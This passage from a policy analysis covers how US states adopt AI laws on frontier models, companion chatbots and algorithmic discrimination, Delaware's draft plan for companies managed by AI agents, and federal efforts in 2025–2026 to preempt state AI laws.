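Because the three states' laws share text, a company can largely satisfy all of them with a single framework. Supporters in Illinois wanted the states to create a national standard themselves, and lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty (2026)). This pattern resembles the California effect more than AV permits did, because a developer's published framework and safety practices apply to the same model everywhere.

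Yet few other states have followed. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists bills on catastrophic risk in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. One of the Massachusetts bills copies California's text, but most of the other bills add their own terms. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Illinois was the only new state to pass a full frontier law, while Connecticut had adopted only the protection for employees who report dangers.

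Democrats controlled all three states that passed the laws, but not all Republicans opposed them. Illinois's Senate has 40 Democrats and passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026), so at least 12 Republicans voted for it.

### Chatbot laws in both parties' states

Chatbot laws have spread much faster. Student Privacy Compass (2026) counted nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots introduced in 2026, and Brennen counted more than 100. In 2025, California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. By July 1, 2026, another 14 such laws had passed, six in Democratic-controlled states and eight in Republican-controlled states. Nebraska's legislature voted 49 to 0 for its law and attached it to a bill on farm data privacy (AI Law Wiki).

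Brennen finds that most of the new laws build on the two from 2025. They require a company to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address dangers including self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Washington's law, for instance, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026)).

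The parties disagree mainly about age checks and parental supervision, and Republican bills are more likely to require strong versions of both. States also differ on which products they cover. Georgia's SB 540, for example, covers chatbots built into other platforms, with no exemption.

Advocacy groups have also supplied bill text. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* offers legislators a model bill and help with passing it, and rates state bills by how well they protect minors. The model bill gives legislators an easy way to start, but its availability doesn't show how much of it ended up in any of the 14 laws.

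Federal pressure may have pushed legislators towards this subject. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws named child safety as an area the federal government should not preempt. Brennen suggests that this exception made child safety laws seem safer to pass, although chatbots would probably have attracted attention anyway. If he is right, coercion can influence which subjects states regulate without stopping them from regulating.

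The rapid spread of these laws is a slightly misleading guide to how states will regulate AI agents, because most companion chatbots only talk. Some products will also act, such as a companion that books and pays for its user's travel. The usual chatbot law would require the company to disclose that the companion is a machine, but would not limit what the companion could buy. California has considered stricter rules. In May 2026, both chambers passed bills that would require yearly risk assessments and independent audits for child safety, according to Steptoe.

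### Colorado's act finds no followers

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or an apartment. The law would have covered an agent that screened job applicants. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses also had to manage risks and assess the system's likely impact.

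No state copied it in 2025. Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 AI bills that could affect private companies, and 11 percent of them covered similar high-risk systems. Of those high-risk bills, five got past one chamber and 19 never moved beyond introduction. Virginia's legislature passed a comparable bill, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's Senate cut its version down to little more than disclosure rules, and even that did not become law.

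Colorado's own legislators then postponed the act in a special session in 2025 and replaced it after the governor proposed a new framework (DU CAID (2026)). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, soon after the 2026 session ended. Its sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind the original act (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). Brennen describes the new law as much narrower, and the year as a "near total collapse" for broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

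Colorado's act never took effect in its original form, so the states that declined to copy it had no results to judge it by. Industry and free-market groups had warned that laws like it would stifle innovation and make the United States less competitive. Gluck and colleagues also report that critics compared such laws with the European Union's AI Act, while civil society groups answered that they were much narrower. Those warnings point to competition as the reason states declined, but legislators could also have concluded from the text alone that the act was too complicated to enforce, which would be closer to learning.

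Legislators in other states had certainly heard about Colorado's act. A bipartisan working group brought together legislators from most states to discuss AI bills, and its leaders included Rodriguez and James Maroney, the sponsor of Connecticut's bill. The group helped legislators share ideas and definitions, but it couldn't secure the votes to pass their bills. Gluck and colleagues call Colorado's definitions "quietly influential", so parts of the act may survive in laws that don't resemble it overall.

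### Where legislators find their text

Copying is easy to see in these examples because the passages are long or the terms are unusual, but it is harder to measure across all AI bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and another from ALEC, a group that writes model bills for conservative state legislators. Workday, which sells human resources software, reportedly wrote the third.

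They split each text into sentences and scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions it would take to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model text scored 80 percent or more.

| Model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | In 2024 | In 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
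| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That is at most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the total. The Workday matches may have fallen in 2025 because journalists exposed the company's role in 2024.

The table also shows why similar text doesn't prove that a bill was copied from a model. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, so the matching 2023 bills probably came first. The Committee may have borrowed from them, or both may have used an older text. The study would miss a legislature that copied another state's bill instead of one of the three models. It also ended before California passed SB 53 or the wave of chatbot bills began.

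Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* compares more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 with one another. Many of the matches were between bills from the same state, where legislators reintroduced a failed bill in a later session or filed duplicates in the same session. Kim also found similar language across states, but only limited reuse of another state's text in later sessions. Counting matching bills can therefore overstate how often bills spread between states.

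Copying may be more common where no legislature has to vote. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice on AI that 35 states and Puerto Rico have issued to schools. In 78 percent of cases the guidance cited TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, and some documents reproduced its model guidance almost word for word. States that cited other states mostly cited a few early ones, such as Oregon and Washington. Wisconsin labelled some material as "borrowed from" Washington. The priorities in the documents were unrelated to party. This looks like emulation, made easier because the guidance is not binding and companies have little reason to fight it.

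States have also set up committees to study AI before regulating it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. The count in Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) was 34 because it included standing committees that had taken on the subject.

In principle, states would learn from each other's results through these committees. But Migineishvili and colleagues found that the reports emphasized benefits over risks, and that their discussions of risk tended to be cursory. The committees also had few results to study. When Illinois passed its frontier law, California's had been in force for less than five months.

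### What predicts adoption

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) applies event history analysis, the method researchers used to study lotteries, to state AI laws. It covers 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and tests the influence of each state's economy, politics and population, and of earlier adoptions in other states.

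Adoption by neighbouring or ideologically similar states made no significant difference to whether a state adopted AI laws. States were less likely to adopt them when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI in hard times because voters see it as a threat to jobs. There was weak evidence that states with larger economies and states under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws.

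The economic results have other possible explanations. Unemployment was highest in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short. The inflation figure was national, so it can't explain why one state acted and another did not, and with so few years of data, its apparent effect could come from anything else that changed across the country. The model also counted creating a committee to study AI as adopting an AI policy, the same as banning discriminatory insurance algorithms.

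Votes by individual legislators showed a clearer pattern. On bills to protect consumers from AI, being a Republican lowered the predicted chance of a yes vote from 99.8 to 84 percent. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, party had no consistent effect. Legislators were also more likely to support a consumer bill if they sat on the committee that handled it. This finding concerns individual legislators and ordinary committees, although Migineishvili and colleagues cite the work as showing that states with AI study committees pass more consumer protection laws.

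A later study, *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), compared pairs of states and also found that geographic proximity did not drive adoption. It attributed adoption more to a state's economic capacity and the professionalism of its institutions. Parinandi and colleagues, however, found that a legislature's professionalism did not predict whether it considered AI bills.

It makes some sense that neighbouring states influence AI laws less than lottery laws, since a gambler can drive across the border to buy a ticket, but an AI service is equally available from any state. Still, the evidence against a neighbour effect is weak, because Mallinson and Jansa found such early estimates unreliable.

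Party seems to matter more in counts of AI bills introduced than in counts of laws passed. Denford, Dawson and colleagues studied introduced bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026) and found the most activity in younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states. Democrats introduced more than 75 percent of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, but Republicans introduced nearly 41 percent of those that became law. By July 2026, according to Brennen, 61 percent of Republican-controlled states and 69 percent of Democratic-controlled ones had passed at least one AI law that year.

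Party therefore seems to affect which AI laws a state passes more than whether it passes any. So far, only Democratic states have passed frontier laws, and mostly Republican states have banned AI personhood, while both Democratic and Republican states have passed chatbot laws. Frontier laws have only three adoptions, far too few for researchers to test this pattern with the usual models. Chatbot laws have about 16, which is getting close to the 20 or so at which Mallinson and Jansa's estimates began to stabilize.

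## Delaware's plan for companies run by AI agents, and other state bids for AI business

While some states ban AI personhood, Delaware is considering a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), that an AI agent would manage. The proposal is the clearest case so far of a state competing for AI agents, as Arizona once competed for Uber's self-driving cars.

The plan began in 2025, when the legislature asked the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which firms operate under relaxed rules for a limited time. The commission gave the job to a subcommittee, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). In a press release carried by Delaware News, one state senator said the sandbox would put Delaware "ahead of other states". Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez was less certain, telling the commission "we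 have way more questions than any kind of answer", according to Government Technology.

A 36-page draft bill followed in June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

### What the agent could do

A business that wanted an AIC would first apply to a committee for a place in the sandbox. Once admitted, it would file a certificate with the Secretary of State and become the AIC's only owner. The applicant would have to be a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC). Individuals could not apply, although another part of the draft allows them to own an AIC.

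The owner would appoint an AI agent as manager to run the business without routine human supervision. The agent would have to record every action it took. The AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and it could own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued. If the vending-machine agent ordered live fish for an AIC, the AIC would owe the money, not the firm that set it up.

Under the June text, the owner would keep one important power, the sole right to start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. However, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that agents could file lawsuits.

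The draft lets the AI agent make decisions without human approval but requires several people to be reachable. The applicant must name an individual as its contact with the state. Another individual represents the owner. A registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers, must have someone in its Delaware office during business hours.

The draft also sets rules for deciding what software knew or intended, a question courts would soon face. It presumes that an agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends any result a prudent person would have foreseen. An AIC that sold a recalled heater would therefore struggle to claim it didn't know about the recall if the notice was in its agent's files.

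Read literally, the draft would bar AICs from testing their services with consumers, because it allows testing only with "counterparties", a term that covers entities but not individuals. The drafters may not have meant this, because the draft also requires an AIC to tell its counterparties how to make a consumer complaint.

### Who pays for a mistake

Like the owner of an LLC, the owner of an AIC would generally not be liable for its debts. The draft makes exceptions if the owner used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it do business the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. The owner could also lose protection if the AIC was not "adequately capitalized" when the harmful act occurred.

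To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. It must also hold a minimum amount in cash or similar assets, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum. Insurance is optional for AICs, whereas California requires $5 million of coverage for AVs. *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about insurance for company directors and officers, calls the AIC an entirely new challenge for that industry.

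It is unclear how much the liability shield would protect an AIC's owner. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has $300,000 in cash and owes $150,000, so it passes the test. Then its agent makes a mistake that costs a supplier $500,000, and the AIC owes $650,000. If the owner is shielded and all creditors share equally, the supplier recovers about $230,000. But the draft also requires the owner to add enough money to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would require the owner to add more than $450,000, which would cover the whole claim. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

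Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He is right if courts give the duty to add capital a narrow reading. But Zeberkiewicz describes the shield as the incentive for joining, so a broad reading would leave few businesses with much reason to apply.

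### Supervision in private

The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The governor and the Secretary would appoint six of the ten. The committee would normally decide applications within 30 days, and could exempt applicants from Delaware rules they asked to avoid. The agency in charge of a rule could veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

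Applicants must swear that they can shut their agent down. The Secretary could suspend an AIC immediately, or order it dissolved, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the owner was breaking the law or harming the state's residents. Immediate suspension is much faster than the Texas procedure for dangerous AVs. Creditors could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital or had gone 30 days without an agent.

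Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the act would expire three years after enactment unless legislators extended it. The committee's final report would be due six months after the last test ends, which could be after the act has expired. Legislators might therefore have to decide whether to keep AICs before reading the report.

Outsiders would see little in the meantime. Records that companies submitted to the committee would be exempt from Delaware's public records law, and the committee would not have to publish interim reports. No one could challenge its decisions under the state's ordinary procedure for judicial review. Other states could learn from California's public crash reports, despite their faults, but a legislator elsewhere wanting to know how often AICs defaulted on contracts would have to wait for whatever Delaware chose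 to publish.

### Why Delaware wants AICs

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and Spotlight Delaware reports that their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The sandbox itself would earn little, because each AIC would pay $1,000 a year and Delaware would need 20,000 of them to raise its income from companies by 1 percent. Larger revenue would come later, if AICs became as common as LLCs.

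Delaware is also trying to keep the companies it already has. Elon Musk has attacked its courts and urged companies to leave, and Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Meanwhile, Governor Matt Meyer has been openly enthusiastic about AI. In April 2026, when the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox.

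Supporters also argue that an AIC would improve accountability. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that a legal identity would give injured parties a defined target. They warn that the activity will move offshore unless the United States creates a careful legal framework for it. Foreign competition is at least conceivable, since Argentina's president has proposed a corporation with no human owner or director, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. But an injured party can already sue whoever uses the agent. An AIC would make the defendant easier to identify, but that defendant might have less money to pay damages.

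John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework for AICs. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the plan's two public advocates are the official who would run the sandbox and the founder of the firm building it. Google had a similar role in Nevada, where its lawyer helped officials write the first AV rules.

### The letter from Congress

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer that AICs could help owners escape liability for harm done by AI. He asked for documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, his committee also complained of a lack of transparency. Comer also wrote that he suspects companies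 could use such state initiatives to keep out competitors, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026).

Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. As of November 19, the proposal was still a draft and no legislator had introduced it (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass.

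### A company's law travels with it

When Arizona welcomed Uber's test cars, the danger was on Arizona's roads, but a company can be formed in one state and operate in others. American courts generally follow the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its managers and its owners. If a Delaware corporation has its offices and all its shareholders in Chicago, Delaware law still determines what its directors owe those shareholders. Most states also use the law of the state where an LLC was formed to decide whether its owners must pay its debts. One state's statute can therefore affect companies in all fifty states, even if no other legislature copies it.

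The rule does not cover a company's dealings with the public, so an AIC that sold insurance in Ohio would still need an Ohio licence. Delaware could waive only its own regulations.

Delaware's draft goes further by trying to apply Delaware law to an AIC's contracts unless they provide otherwise. Anyone who dealt with an AIC after receiving the required disclosures would also be treated as having agreed to bring disputes only in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries. An Ohio supplier with an unpaid bill, for example, would have to sue in Delaware.

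Someone who never dealt with the AIC, such as a person whose data its agent leaked, would not have agreed to any terms and could sue in their home state. It is unclear whether a court in another state would honour the liability shield. The court might do so by treating the AIC like an out-of-state LLC, or it might decide that its own state's law on responsibility for agents takes priority. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy might not settle the question, because the owner would be blaming a separate company.

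This makes the incentive to relax rules stronger than it was for AVs. In the earlier example of two states competing for a test fleet, the state that won the fleet also suffered the $4 million of harm. Delaware has about 0.3 percent of the American population. If an AIC's agent did $4 million of harm spread evenly across the country, Delaware would bear about $12,000 of it but collect all the fees.

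Legal scholars have argued for half a century about whether competition for incorporations leads to bad law. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers had reason to choose states with good law. Winter's argument applies to people who can set terms or refuse to deal with a company, such as suppliers who can ask an AIC for payment in advance, but not to strangers harmed by the AIC's agent.

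Delaware has reasons for restraint. Its income depends on companies and investors trusting its courts, and a scandal involving AICs could damage that trust. Kahan, a law professor at New York University, also describes an "ever-present threat of federal intervention" in Delaware's corporate law. The state can police its companies too. About a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring, Delaware's justice department subpoenaed the company (Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

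Other states may also copy the AIC, though they don't yet have a statute to copy. Wyoming created the first American LLC in 1977, and every state had a version by the late 1990s, mostly because a 1988 federal tax ruling made the form attractive. Quinn reports that several states already recognize businesses governed through blockchain software.

### Sandboxes and the right to compute

Utah opened the first state sandbox for AI in general under a 2024 law. Its AI office negotiates an agreement with each company, which can reduce penalties or relax particular rules for a year, with one possible extension. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a New York company, could use AI to renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. An AI agent is therefore already acting for patients in a field where a mistake can injure someone. Lessons from the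 office's work on mental health chatbots also contributed to a 2025 law regulating them.

Texas's broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026, includes a sandbox where companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain state licences. The law's prohibitions, such as the one on systems intended to encourage self-harm, still apply. Counting Delaware's plan, three states now share the same general idea, which has spread further than any particular legal text. Utah negotiates over individual rules, Texas has a general testing programme, and Delaware would add a new kind of company.

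Montana took a different approach in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. It requires any government restriction on the lawful private use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. Courts usually reserve such a demanding test for rights like free speech. The act would make it harder for a Montana city to restrict AI agents, but a later legislature could override it with an ordinary law. The act also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

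This law did become a template. The conservative group ALEC adopted a version as a model bill, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed their own versions in 2025. New Hampshire's proposal was a constitutional amendment, which would bind later legislatures.

No AI company is publicly known to have moved its headquarters because of any of these offers. Doctronic went to Utah for permission to operate there, much as Waymo expands into states that allow robotaxis. Delaware's offer would not require a move. A developer in San Francisco could set up a Delaware subsidiary, form an AIC under it and keep every employee and computer in California.

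## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress and the White House had been trying to restrict state AI initiatives for more than a year when James Comer warned Delaware in October 2026 that Congress might do so. None of their attempts has yet displaced a state law.

| Date | Federal step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate removes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | None, as it never became law |
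| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Binds federal agencies, not states |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House publishes recommendations for a national AI law | None |
| April 24, 2026 | The Justice Department joins a lawsuit against Colorado | Depends on a court ruling, which never came |
| June 4, 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan release a draft bill | None unless enacted |
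| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a policy statement | Would not bind courts |
| July 23, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce a narrower bill | None unless enacted |
| September 29, 2026 | AI companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan proposes keeping stronger state laws | None unless enacted |

### A moratorium with nothing in return

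In 2025 Republicans in Congress added the moratorium to a large budget bill. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the moratorium would have preempted every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing". A state could still have used its ordinary fraud law against a scam run by an AI agent, but it could not have enforced a law written for agents.

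State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected to the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports. The first SELF DRIVE Act had offered federal safety reports in exchange for preemption, but the moratorium offered nothing comparable, which probably helps explain why almost no senator defended it.

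The idea returned that November, when Trump called for "one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed him, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. After Republicans in Congress considered adding a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill but gave up (reported in the news story *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*), Trump acted without Congress.

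### What the executive order does

Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions to federal officials:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- States on that list would lose part of their money from a federal broadband programme, namely the funds not spent on building networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
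- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC would explain when its law against deceptive practices overrides state law.
- White House advisers would draft a statute for Congress. It could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers, or state governments' own use of AI.

The Commerce Department was due to publish its list of state laws in March 2026 but still had not done so that spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay weakened the rest of the order. The broadband penalty applies to states on the list, so no state could lose money until the list came out. The Federal Communications Commission's deadline also runs from the list's publication.

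The funding conditions have a legal weakness too, because an agency can attach only conditions that Congress has allowed. When the federal government pushed states to raise the drinking age, Congress wrote the condition into a statute. Trump's order applies the broadband penalty only as far as federal law permits, so a state that lost money could ask a court whether Congress had authorized the condition.

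### What a court needs to find preemption

The Constitution makes itself, treaties and federal statutes supreme over state law. An agency's regulations can also override state law if Congress gave the agency power to make them. An executive order is mainly an instruction to the president's own officials. It can override state law only if it uses a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and Congress has given no president a general power to cancel state AI laws.

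A developer asking a judge to block Illinois's frontier law would have to identify a federal statute or valid regulation that preempts it expressly, by occupying the field, or through a conflict. The developer would have little to point to, because no federal statute sets general safety duties for AI developers. Neither Trump's preference for light regulation nor Congress's failure to act would be enough.

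Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this argument since the week Trump signed the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his objections to each later step, including the FTC's proposed statement, which the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to release for comment.

The FTC argues that the FTC Act, which forbids companies to deceive consumers, already preempts some state AI laws. In its view, if a state required a developer to alter truthful outputs to avoid discrimination, the developer would have to deceive its users and could not obey both laws. The FTC applied this reasoning to laws like Colorado's AI act.

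This argument starts from a statute, as a preemption argument should, but its factual premise is doubtful. A company can often reduce discrimination by testing a hiring tool or removing an irrelevant variable, neither of which makes the tool's answers false. It could also tell users what it changed. EPIC objects that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives the agency's opinion, and courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

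The task force can also challenge state laws on constitutional grounds other than preemption. The order suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The order also mentions laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That argument could become a more serious threat to frontier developer laws, because they require companies to publish how they manage risk.

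### The Colorado case ended without an answer

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's act against algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. The department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It asked the court to declare the act unlawful and block it, PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reports.

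The Justice Department based its case on equal protection rather than preemption. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups such as races and sexes, yet exempted some discrimination intended to promote diversity. A victory on this ground could have threatened similar discrimination laws elsewhere, but would have had little bearing on laws about catastrophic risk or companion chatbots, which don't depend on comparing groups.

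Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed the same day to hold off enforcement, and the judge approved the pause within hours, according to Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. xAI agreed to wait to request a preliminary injunction until Weiser had finished writing rules under the act, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on that request. On May 14, before any court had ruled on the original act, Governor Polis signed the narrower replacement.

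### Three years without state laws on AI development

The White House's March recommendations asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan compromise, a 269-page discussion draft.

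The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would bar states and cities from having any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Development means what happens before a developer makes a model available, including setting its training goals, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate AI after release, apply their general laws and let people sue for damages.

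The draft's effect on state laws about AI agents depends largely on whom a state regulates. The draft counts a company as a developer if it fine-tunes another company's model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. If a bank fine-tuned a model to approve loans, a state could not dictate how the bank trained it but could still restrict how the bank used it. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy would also survive, because it applies to lawsuits after harm has occurred. Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies would survive too.

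The boundary is less clear for laws that apply to products but affect training. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a fairly short list of laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the list included California's requirement to publish training data summaries and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. Her office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

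Bullock expects courts to read the clause more broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so judges would look to cases on similar language. In one such case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court held that the ban did this in effect, even though California had written it as a rule about sales.

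By the same reasoning, the draft could preempt a chatbot law if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft might therefore preempt some child safety laws and would almost certainly preempt Texas's broad AI law and Colorado's replacement act. It would be less likely to preempt a limit on what an agent may spend, because a company can usually enforce such a limit with payment settings outside the model.

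### What states would get for giving up their laws

In exchange, the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Federally licensed organizations would audit them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Unless Congress acted again, these federal duties and the developers' protection from state laws would both expire after three years.

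Bullock makes a good case for federal audits. Illinois's law lets developers choose and pay their own auditors and gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, so auditors may compete by going easy on developers. The Commerce Department could write rules on conflicts of interest and withdraw the licences of bad auditors. Bullock still judged the draft harmful overall, mainly because it would stop states from passing new laws from 2027 through 2029, when AI may pose greater risks.

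Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objected to preemption, telling Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state AI law into a federal ceiling. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) found state lawmakers worried again. The draft also faced doubts from the other side, because the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

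### The narrower bill of July

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of these objections in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23.

| | Moratorium, 2025 | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Nearly all AI-specific laws | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports |
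| State laws kept | Generally applicable laws | General laws and laws on AI after release | General laws, and laws on the use of AI, the protection of minors and government AI |
| Duration | 10 years | 3 years | No end date |
| New federal duties | Essentially none | Published frameworks, incident reports and audits twice a year | Published frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits and continuing assessment of the largest developers |

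The scope of the bill's clause on state law is much closer to that of the federal rules it would create. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. But the bill bars states from imposing "new" obligations, so a state could argue that a law already in force before the bill passed imposes nothing new. The sponsors evidently intended to override such laws, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give that intention.

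State attorneys general could receive companies' incident reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. No state's frontier AI law grants an equivalent power, although California used a similar one to suspend Cruise's driverless cars.

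The bill would restrain the states, but it borrows much from their laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and Bullock had already found that parts of the June draft copied California's transparency rules almost word for word. State laws can therefore influence national policy even if Congress later overrides them.

### Two bills about agents

Neither of Obernolte and Trahan's bills regulates an ordinary business that uses an agent. Two proposals in the Senate come closer.

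Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 30. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes the draft's federal registry of trusted agents and its requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests before their own. Under that duty, a travel-booking agent could not favor a worse flight from an airline that pays its developer a commission.

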